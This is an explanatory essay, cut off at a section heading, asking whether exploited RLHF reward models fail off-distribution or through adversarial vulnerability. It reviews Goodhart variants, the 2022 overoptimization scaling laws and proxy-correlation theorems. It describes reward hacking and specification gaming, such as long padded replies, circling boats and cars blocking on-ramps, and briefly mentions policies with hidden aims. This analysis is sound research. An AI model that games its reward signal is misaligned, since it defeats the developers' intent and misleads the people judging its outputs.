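# Exploited reward models: off-distribution failure or adversarial vulnerability?

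## How a learned reward model can be exploited

A reward model is a neural network that assigns numerical scores to another model's outputs. Developers train it on judgements, made by people or other AI systems, about which of two outputs is better. They then use its scores to train a second network, called the policy, which defines a probability distribution over outputs given an input. For a chatbot, the input is a user's prompt and the output is a reply. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it to teach qualities, such as helpfulness or good style, that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

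The score is a proxy for the true reward, which is what the developers wanted the judgements to capture. When the two differ, training optimizes the score. An exploit is an output that optimization can reach and that the reward model scores far above its true reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives two examples from chat models: long, confident replies that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write) that raise the score through some accident of the reward model's training.

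Such a failure can be described in several ways. The search for high scores may have moved outside the region that the training data covered, and the reward model is wrong there. Or a directed search might be able to fool the network almost anywhere, even close to its training data. These may be the same failure, or the cause may be a policy with aims of its own. Choosing among these descriptions requires knowing how the training works.

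### From comparisons to a score

The usual training data for a reward model consists of a prompt, two replies to it, and a record of which reply an annotator preferred. To turn such choices into scores, developers borrow the Bradley–Terry model from the statistics of paired comparison. It assumes that every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, and dividing top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$, gives

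$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning the comparison. A response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance, and one that leads by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

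The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, on average over the dataset,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big),$$

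where $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the chosen reply leads by 3 the loss is about 0.05; if it trails by 3 the loss is about 3.05, and the weights get a hard push.

This loss constrains only the scores of replies that people compared. The network still returns a score for any text, and nearly all of those scores are extrapolations. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is limited evidence that the extrapolations are reliable, because the held-out replies come from the same source as the training replies. In one test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI study, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with human labelers nearly as often as the labelers agreed with one another, which was 66.9% of the time. Under strong enough optimization, the study's reward model still became anti-correlated with human preferences.

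### From a score to a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. If the policy writes a reply with probability $p$, best-of-$n$ can raise that probability to at most $np$, because the reply must be among the draws to be selected.

Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Repeated often enough, this can make commonplace a reply that the original policy would practically never have written. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, and for this reason RLHF typically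 includes a penalty on the distance the policy has moved. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical and large when $P$ puts substantial probability where $Q$ puts very little. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not a true distance, because swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. The training objective is then

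$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy (usually the policy before reinforcement learning), and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of divergence from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

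This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x, y)}{\beta}\right),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy takes the old probability of each reply and multiplies it by an exponential of the score. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows what errors do. Suppose the reward model overrates one reply by a single point and $\beta$ is 0.1. The error alone multiplies that reply's weight by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) contains the same warning about errors in pooling the preferences of different annotators: they can look minor while the reward is being learned, and policy optimization can then magnify them.

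*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, lists several purposes for the KL penalty, one of which is to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. This rationale assumes that the reward model has such a range and that the danger lies outside it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this. KL divergence counts every kind of change to the policy. Some changes produce a large divergence without affecting either the learned or the true reward, while extremely small, well-targeted changes could alter the policy's behavior substantially with little divergence. If some of those small changes exploit the reward model, staying near the starting point does not guarantee safety.

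Overoptimization occurs when training continues past the point where the true reward begins to fall. Detecting it requires the true reward, but asking people to judge every output is expensive. Many experiments therefore use a gold reward instead, which is the score from a second, fixed reward model that stands in for the human annotators. This gold model provides the comparisons used to train the learned reward model and is later used to check the results. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the learned one, to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture.

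### The "Abstract Rewards" entry of 2016

Both of the main descriptions appear in a short passage that predates RLHF for language models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed six sources of what they called reward hacking, in which a solution satisfies the letter of an objective but misses the designer's intent. Under one of these, "Abstract Rewards", they noted that a sophisticated reward function will have to refer to abstract concepts, that neural networks may have to learn those concepts, and that such networks can be vulnerable to "adversarial counterexamples". They then made a broader claim that a learned reward function over a high-dimensional space may be open to hacking "if it has pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

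The first claim concerns adversarial vulnerability, where a person or process finds an input that fools the learned concept. The input need not be far from the training data.

The second claim is harder to classify because it places the problem along some direction in the space of outputs without specifying how far along. For example, if the direction is length, annotators compared replies of 50 to 300 words, and the score keeps rising with length but becomes absurd only at 5,000 words, then an optimizer has to leave the data to reach the absurd scores. This is plainly a failure of extrapolation. But the direction could also be an odd combination of word choices, where one short step from an ordinary reply is enough to produce an absurd score. In that case, the second claim describes the same weakness as the first. The phrase "more broadly" suggests that adversarial counterexamples were considered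 a special case of a wider problem, which fits either description.

The list has a separate entry for Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the law with a cleaning robot. The robot's success is ordinarily proportional to the bleach it uses, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. They call another entry, on feedback loops, a special case of Goodhart's law, but they draw no such link for the entry on abstract rewards. This is only weak evidence that they saw the two as distinct, because the list is informal and its entries can overlap. Still, the passage describes both extremal failure and adversarial vulnerability, so citing it as an early statement of only one leaves out half of it.

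### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" covers several mechanisms, and the standard division comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They speak of a Goodhart effect when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four kinds:

- **Regressional Goodhart**: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it.
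- **Extremal Goodhart**: selecting for high values of the proxy leads to a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds.
- **Causal Goodhart**: whoever acts on the proxy disturbs the causal connection that made it informative.
- **Adversarial Goodhart**: another agent, with a different goal, exploits the proxy.

Regressional Goodhart affects every reward model. If the score equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score among n replies will be partly due to luck. But in this simple model, the highest-scoring reply is still better on average than one picked at random. Such noise can therefore explain why the true reward is lower than the score suggests, but there must be another cause if the true reward itself falls.

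Extremal Goodhart comes in two forms. In the first, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the learned relationship is an approximation that is accurate enough in the observed region. Their example is a curve fitted with a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in that region; selection then moves to a region where those terms matter. In the second, a change of regime, the learned relationship may be correct in the observed region, but a different one holds elsewhere, as when a wind gauge reads too low above its design limit. More data or a bigger network might help an insufficient reward model learn the missing terms, but comparisons between ordinary replies can't reveal a regime that ordinary replies never enter, however many are collected.

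In a causal failure, a confident tone might accompany real knowledge in the replies that annotators see, and the policy might learn to produce the tone without the knowledge. The standard example of an adversarial failure is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where people began to breed cobras after the authorities offered a bounty on dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a hostile agent can do damage by causing extremal effects, worsening regressional ones, or intervening causally. Adversarial Goodhart therefore identifies who is exploiting the proxy, but the other categories are still needed to explain how the proxy fails.

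*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward, and calls this an extreme form of Goodhart's law. "Extreme" here describes how bad the outcome is and does not imply that extremal Goodhart is the mechanism.

### Three uses of "adversarial"

An adversarial example is an input built by directed search to make a model err, classically by slightly changing an ordinary input. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. The counterpart for a reward model would be a reply that differs little from an ordinary one but scores much higher, though no reader would think it better. Adversarial examples are distinct from adversarial Goodhart because their definition doesn't involve another agent or its goals.

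Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that reward models may be harder to attack than the classifiers in most work on adversarial examples. An attacker can usually give a classifier any input, but a trained agent would have to produce the deceptive observations by acting in its environment, which may be difficult or impossible. This offers little protection when the policy is a language model, because its reply goes straight into the reward model. The main obstacle is then that training may never find a deceptive string.

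The word "adversarial" has three meanings in this literature, and much of the disagreement comes from switching between them. It can describe a property of the scoring function. In this sense, a reward model is adversarially vulnerable if it errs badly on some inputs that are close to ones it judges well, even if nobody ever looks for those inputs.

"Adversarial" can also describe a search that uses the reward model's own scores or gradients to find inputs the model misjudges. Amodei and colleagues used the word in this sense when they wrote that a learning system has an "adversarial relationship" with its reward function. Training pushes the system toward whatever earns reward, intended or not, and this requires no malice. Best-of-n sampling is a mild case because the samples come from the unaltered policy and the reward model is used only to choose among them.

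Lastly, "adversary" can refer to an agent with other goals, as in adversarial Goodhart. The cobra breeders were adversaries in this sense, but gradient descent is not. Finding an exploit in a trained policy's reward model does not show whether the policy could be one.

### What hangs on the description

The choice between these descriptions matters because they imply different repairs. If exploits lie outside the training data, developers can keep the policy near that data, collect new judgements wherever the policy has gone, or have the reward model estimate its uncertainty. If the reward model is vulnerable even close to its training data, a policy that stays near the data can still find exploits. Developers then have to change the scoring function itself, for instance by training it on inputs found by searching for its errors, a remedy Amodei and colleagues had already listed. If the policy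 has aims of its own, a better reward model removes one opportunity for exploitation but doesn't change those aims.

Leike and colleagues charted remedies against problems in much this way. They treated distributional shift and reward hacking as separate problems, and counted the reward model's weakness to adversarial inputs as reward hacking, along with tampering, where an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward. For distributional shift, they suggested online feedback (new judgements gathered while the policy trains), feedback in natural language, uncertainty estimates and better inductive biases. For reward hacking, they suggested online feedback again, feedback on behavior other than the agent's own, model-based reinforcement learning, side-constraints and adversarial training. They offered these as directions to explore and did not test them. Only online feedback appears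 on both lists, so its success would do little to show whether exploitation is an off-distribution failure or an adversarial vulnerability. Remedies on only one list, such as uncertainty estimates and adversarial training, should provide better evidence.

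## The view that exploits lie outside the training data

Annotators compare only a small fraction of the replies a policy could write. On one view of exploits, the reward model is accurate on those replies and similar ones, and fails when optimization moves the policy away from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, takes this view, describing reward hacking as a distribution shift in which optimization queries the reward model "in regions not well constrained by preference data". It defines a generalization gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences among the replies that produced its data and among the optimized policy's replies. This failure is extremal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's terminology.

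### A straight line fitted to short answers

Suppose that the quality of an answer depends only on its length, and that

$$q(x) = x - \frac{x^2}{8},$$

with $x$ in hundreds of words. Longer answers are better up to 400 words and worse from there on, and an answer of more than 800 words is worse than no answer at all. A developer who doesn't know this formula collects answers spread evenly between 50 and 200 words, measures the quality of each, and fits a straight line by least squares. The line is about $0.17 + 0.69x$.

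| Words | True quality | Score from the line |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 125 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 5.67 |
| 1,000 | −2.50 | 7.05 |

The line stays within 0.05 of true quality between 50 and 200 words, and its correlation with true quality is about 0.998. Quality and score both rise throughout this range, so the line ranks every pair of training answers correctly, and a test on held-out comparisons would not reveal a problem. But at 1,000 words the line predicts about 7, while true quality is −2.5.

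An optimizer can find this exploit just by writing longer answers. Even a thorough search among answers of 50 to 200 words would find no errors large enough to be worth exploiting. Adding another million answers from the same range would not change the line, but fitting a curve with a squared term would recover $q$ exactly from the existing data.

A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line and could learn the bend. But many curves agree up to 200 words and diverge after that, so they fit the data equally well. Which one the network learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the tendencies built into its architecture and training.

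### The scaling-law experiment of 2022

The experiment most often cited for this view comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. It used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model from the InstructGPT project on instruction-following. A policy wrote pairs of replies to a broad range of instructions, and the reply with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

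They did this both by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. As the measure of optimization they took $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the initial and the optimized policy. For best-of-$n$ the divergence has an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so that 1,000 draws cost about 6 nats and 60,000 draws about 10. With the gold score set to zero for the initial policy, two simple curves fitted the results:

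$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

In both, $\alpha$ measures how much the policy gains at first and $\beta$ how strongly something pulls the gain back. The peaks follow by setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-$n$, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ gives

$$d^\ast = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^\ast) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

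(A caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ gives

$$d^\ast = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^\ast) = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

The best-of-$n$ curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance, and the reinforcement-learning curve does so at $e$ times its peak distance. Beyond those distances, the optimized policy is worse than the one it started from.

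Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying several forms, not by deriving them from theory. They warn that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. However, they settled on the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results only up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$.

With the policy held at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, $\beta$ fell steadily as the proxy reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model appeared as a smaller $\beta$. That benefit can be large because the position of the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha/\beta$ rose from 2 to 4, for instance, the peak would move from $d \approx 2.7$ to $d \approx 20$.

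More data helped too, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through a small dataset four times did not raise the gold score, but using four times as many distinct comparisons raised it substantially. Poor coverage would explain this, although new examples help with nearly every problem in machine learning. There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. That finding fits the off-distribution view less well, because in the length example the reward model failed despite perfect accuracy on held-out comparisons.

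The policy's size made little difference to overoptimization, though only two sizes were compared. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster, as it should have if exploitation depended on the policy's skill at finding errors. The result fits the view that exploitation depends on how far a policy has moved from the data, since the two policies' gold scores should then peak at about the same distance.

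No fixed KL divergence marks the point at which a policy leaves the reward model's training distribution. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce the same amount of useful optimization or overoptimization. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Later work mostly extends this view. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines at high KL divergence in direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The problem persists in these methods because the comparisons still cover only some replies and the policy still has to extrapolate.

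### From a falling curve to extremal Goodhart

Regressional Goodhart alone would not make the gold score fall. Let the gold reward be $X$ and the proxy $X + Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise. If both are normally distributed, then among replies with proxy score $c$ the average gold reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

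The fraction at the end is always positive. When signal and noise have zero mean and equal variance, it is one half, so a proxy score of 4 corresponds to an average gold reward of 2, and a proxy score of 6 to one of 3. On average, half of any gain in proxy score is noise, but selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the average gold reward.

Gao and colleagues proved the identity for normally distributed noise and, approximately, for noise confined to a small interval. But their measured curves fell, so they concluded that either the noise violated these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. Heavy-tailed noise, in which very large errors are more likely than under a normal distribution, would violate the assumptions.

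"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gap between $\alpha$ and the proxy's steeper slope to regressional Goodhart, because the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to $d$. It attributes the $\beta$ term, which makes the gold reward peak and then fall without bound, mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimization proceeds, the policy's replies drift out of the reward model's training distribution and the relation between proxy and gold weakens. Gao et al. give answer length as an example, and report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better. On this reading, $\beta$ falls steadily with reward-model size because larger reward models extrapolate better. Gao et al. left out adversarial Goodhart because they thought their models were too weak for it.

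This reading is plausible, but it is an interpretation of two fitted coefficients. The researchers expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the decline and did not check, for example, whether the replies the proxy overrated were unlike those in its training data. Their gold model, a stand-in for human judges, had the same architecture as the proxies, and they acknowledge that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so results may differ when people are the judges. The setup also does not capture human error, since people may prefer a reply that only appears to do what they want.

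Best-of-$n$ also fits the label awkwardly. It never changes the policy, and the proxy was trained on comparisons of that policy's own replies. At $n = 1{,}000$, the winner is typically in the top thousandth of replies to its prompt by proxy score. Among the 180,000 replies in 90,000 comparisons, about 180 should be in the top thousandth for their own prompts. At $n = 60{,}000$, the corresponding number is about three. The training data become sparse as $n$ grows, but they don't stop at a boundary, unlike in the length example, where they stop at 200 words.

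The winning replies don't need to look strange either. For the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water, the reply with the highest proxy score among 10 draws was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 draws it was a sentence about a tornado, a wrong answer in fairly ordinary English, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

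Optimizing a proxy can also lower the true reward when the proxy was not learned from data, which is a further reason for caution about this view. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, built thousands of small artificial environments, each with a true reward and a set of fixed proxies at various distances from it. They optimized the proxies with increasing pressure, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward rose and then fell. Because these proxies had no training data, the fall cannot be explained by the policy leaving the training distribution.

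Their explanation is geometric. Suppose an agent can divide up to one unit of effort between accuracy $a$ and polish $b$, so that $a + b \le 1$. The true reward is $2a + b$ and the proxy is $a + 2b$. Starting from no effort, the agent moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, and both rewards rise until the effort runs out at $a = 1/3$, $b = 2/3$. From there, the agent can raise the proxy only by trading accuracy for polish. When all the effort goes into polish, the proxy has risen from 1.67 to 2 and the true reward has fallen from 1.33 to 1. Both reward formulas stay the same throughout, and the rewards diverge because the effort limit restricts which moves the agent can make.

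Extrapolation errors would produce the rise and fall in the curves from Gao and colleagues. A fixed conflict between two objectives can produce the same shape, so the shape alone doesn't establish the cause.

### Correct generalization over all inputs

The off-distribution account of reward models is part of a wider account of how objectives fail. Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, sorted the ways a stated objective can go wrong by the kind of Goodhart effect. They classed specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the stated objective in an unintended way, as extremal Goodhart. Their example is a boat-racing game whose designers rewarded the boat for hitting blocks along the course. Following the course was only a local maximum of that reward, and the global maximum was to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Krakovna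 and Kumar describe this as extrapolation of the reward beyond the domain its designers had in mind, and hence as a change of regime.

They also count side effects as extremal Goodhart, but of the model-insufficiency type. A reward that doesn't depend on whether a vase breaks has many maxima, most of which are bad by the true objective. They class tampering as causal Goodhart.

Not every case fits the scheme. The straight line in the length example matches neither pattern, because the best length, 400 words, is not a local or global maximum of the line. Krakovna and Kumar were also unsure where to draw the boundary between regressional and extremal effects, since a badly chosen class of models can deviate from the goal in systematic ways. They could not give adversarial Goodhart a single place in the mapping, since an adversary can exploit any gap between proxy and goal. Their mapping shows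 that extremal Goodhart is a natural description of many failures, but it is weak evidence about the cause of any one failure in a neural reward model.

Erik Jenner's forum post *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* (2022) presents the most demanding version of the argument, which assumes that almost nothing else goes wrong. In Jenner's scenario, a perfect reward signal exists but takes too many resources to consult at every step, so developers train a reward model on samples of it. They train the agent and the reward model in parallel, and the agent pursues the learned reward and has no hidden goal. The remaining problem is that the reward model is wrong about some off-distribution events.

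Even so, Jenner argues that a strong enough optimizer may cause disaster, because the space of possible inputs is enormous and nearly all of it is far from the data. A function picked at random from those that fit the data would very likely give some bizarre input a higher score than any real example. Inductive biases make real networks better than random functions, but perhaps not good enough. As an example, Jenner points to the images researchers get when they search for inputs that maximize an image classifier's "Dalmatian" output, which have some features of a Dalmatian but are not pictures of a dog.

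A reward model therefore has to generalize correctly over the whole input space. Jenner calls this a higher bar than resistance to adversarial examples, which concerns inputs close to the training distribution. A reward model could be immune to every small perturbation of an ordinary reply and still give its highest score to an absurd one. In the length example, small changes to a short answer barely alter the line's error, but the line reaches its maximum at infinity.

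The obvious remedy is to gather new judgements during training. Jenner argues that this works if the agent discovers exploits by trying them, because people then see the result and correct the reward model. But it fails if the agent can plan, because an agent with a good model of the world could work out a high-scoring course of action without having tried any part of it, and carry it out before anyone has judged anything similar. Jenner is more confident in the argument as it applies to planning agents than to others.

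This last step applies only weakly to a chatbot whose replies are just read, because people have time to correct the reward model. The first step is also open to challenge, because counting the functions that fit the data shows only that bad extrapolation is possible. How common it is depends on which functions training finds. Jenner allows for this, and would not have been shocked if the problem had not appeared in practice, since stronger models may become more robust. The falling $\beta$ in the 2022 experiment mildly supports that possibility.

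### Theorems on coverage and correlation

Several mathematical results make parts of this view exact. They differ in what they assume.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat overoptimization as covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs while the correct judgement of each input stays the same. They assume that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its weights reproduces human judgement exactly. Training therefore finds the weights that best approximate human judgement on replies from the initial policy. Once the policy changes, different weights are generally better for its new replies, and no amount of data from the initial policy will lead training to them.

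The length example has the same structure. The best straight line rises by 0.69 per hundred words among answers of 50 to 200 words, but falls by 1.5 per hundred words among answers of 900 to 1,100 words. Even unlimited data on short answers would only give a more precise estimate of the rising line. This result depends on the assumption that the reward model is misspecified. If some setting of the weights were exactly right and the data covered every possible reply, enough data would find that setting. Ackermann and colleagues assume that human judgement generally lies outside the class of functions that the reward model can represent.

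In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied whether a learned reward function with low error on the training distribution leads to a policy with low regret. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy available. They proved that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow large regret.

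A simple example shows how both can hold. Let true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a reward model be correct on every reply except a single worthless one, which it scores just above 1. If that reply makes up one in 10,000 of the training data, the average error is about 0.0001. But a policy that maximizes the learned reward produces the worthless reply every time, so its regret is as large as possible. For the positive half, suppose that every possible reply has probability at least $p$ under the training distribution. If the average error is $\varepsilon$, no single error exceeds $\varepsilon/p$, so the regret can't exceed $2\varepsilon/p$.

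The positive half is of almost no use for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are more than $10^{469}$ replies of 100 tokens, so $p$ is below $10^{-469}$, and no attainable error is small enough to help. The negative half is limited because it concerns the worst reward model compatible with a given error, and training may well find a better one. Together, the two halves show that test error on the training distribution can't guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimize, but they don't show that the error is the usual cause of failure.

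A more useful guarantee needs a definition that real proxies can satisfy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It shows that if the agent may choose any policy, including randomized ones, the only unhackable proxies are constant rewards and proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. All other proxies are hackable in this sense, so the definition can't distinguish good ones from bad.

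Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a weaker requirement for a proxy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the goal over the behavior the designers have in mind. They therefore fix a base policy, which in RLHF is the policy before reinforcement learning, and require only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation $r$ over that policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This threshold is stricter than the one for overoptimization, since a policy can pass its peak true reward and still do better than it did at the start. The agent in the effort example starts with a true reward of 0 and ends with 1, so it has overoptimized without hacking.

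The definition fitted all five settings in which it was tested. In each, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy alone reduced the true reward below the base policy's. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short journeys. The two go together in ordinary driving, but a policy optimized for speed has the autonomous cars block the on-ramps, so that the highway flows freely and the cars on the ramps never arrive. In an RLHF setting with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward, unrestrained optimization of the proxy lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. The exploiting policies mostly reached situations that the base policy was very unlikely to reach.

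Their theorem bounds the damage. Let $G$ be the gain in average true reward when a new policy replaces the base policy, and $\tilde G$ the gain in average proxy reward, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The term $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's behavior from the base policy's. For a chatbot that replies once, behavior means the distribution of replies. If $w$ is the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one, $\chi^2$ is the average of $(w-1)^2$ under the base policy. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the new policy favors replies that were rare under the base policy.

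The derivation of the inequality starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times an error term, which also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving to the new policy can raise the average of the error term by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting the error term's largest possible contribution from the proxy's gain and dividing by $r$ gives the bound.

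The theorem assumes that the correlation holds under the base policy and that the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy. It requires no assumptions about the proxy's origin or the kind of error, but its guarantee can be very loose. Suppose the base policy in the length example still writes 50 to 200 words, except that one answer in a million has 1,000 words. The correlation between the line and true quality stays at about 0.997. If a new policy always writes 1,000 words, its proxy reward rises by about 20 standard deviations, but the penalty term is about 77, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 57 standard deviations. The actual loss is about 12. The almost perfect correlation did not prevent this loss, because answers this rare hardly affect a correlation.

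*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) still uses this framework as its starting point. The framework supports the off-distribution view, but its measure of distance, the ratio $w$, compares probabilities and does not measure how similar replies look. A reply that differs from an ordinary one by a single odd word may be extremely improbable under the base policy, and the theorem treats it the same way as 1,000 words of padding.

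### What the view predicts

If exploits lie outside the training data, a reward model should keep agreeing with the true reward on fresh replies from the initial policy, even late in training. Its agreement on the current policy's replies should get worse as that policy moves away from the initial one. A loss of accuracy on both would point to some other fault.

Someone who doesn't know the true reward should also be able to detect exploits. They should be improbable under the initial policy, a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag them, and reward models trained separately on the same data should disagree about them, because the data doesn't force the models to extrapolate in the same way. But separately trained models can still make the same error. For example, straight lines fitted to two different samples of short answers would predict nearly the same reward for a 1,000-word answer,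 and both would be wrong.

Retraining the reward model on judgements of the current policy's replies should restore its accuracy on such replies until the policy shifts again. The laws of Gao and colleagues imply, under simplifying assumptions, that repeating this retraining reduces the loss due to $\beta$ but leaves regressional error unchanged. Further judgements of the initial policy's replies should help much less, particularly if the reward model is misspecified. A policy that stays close to the initial one should be fairly safe, provided the measure of closeness is sensitive enough to increases in replies that the initial policy rarely gave.

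The view's riskiest prediction is that searches close to the training data will rarely find large errors. Suppose someone starts with replies like those the annotators saw and looks for small changes that raise the score without improving the reply, considering only changes that the initial policy might well have made itself. In the length example, such a search gains almost nothing, because the line is accurate to within 0.05 wherever there are data. If searches of this kind regularly find large errors in real reward models, then reward models are less reliable in the region where they were fitted than the view assumes.

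## The view that exploits are adversarial examples

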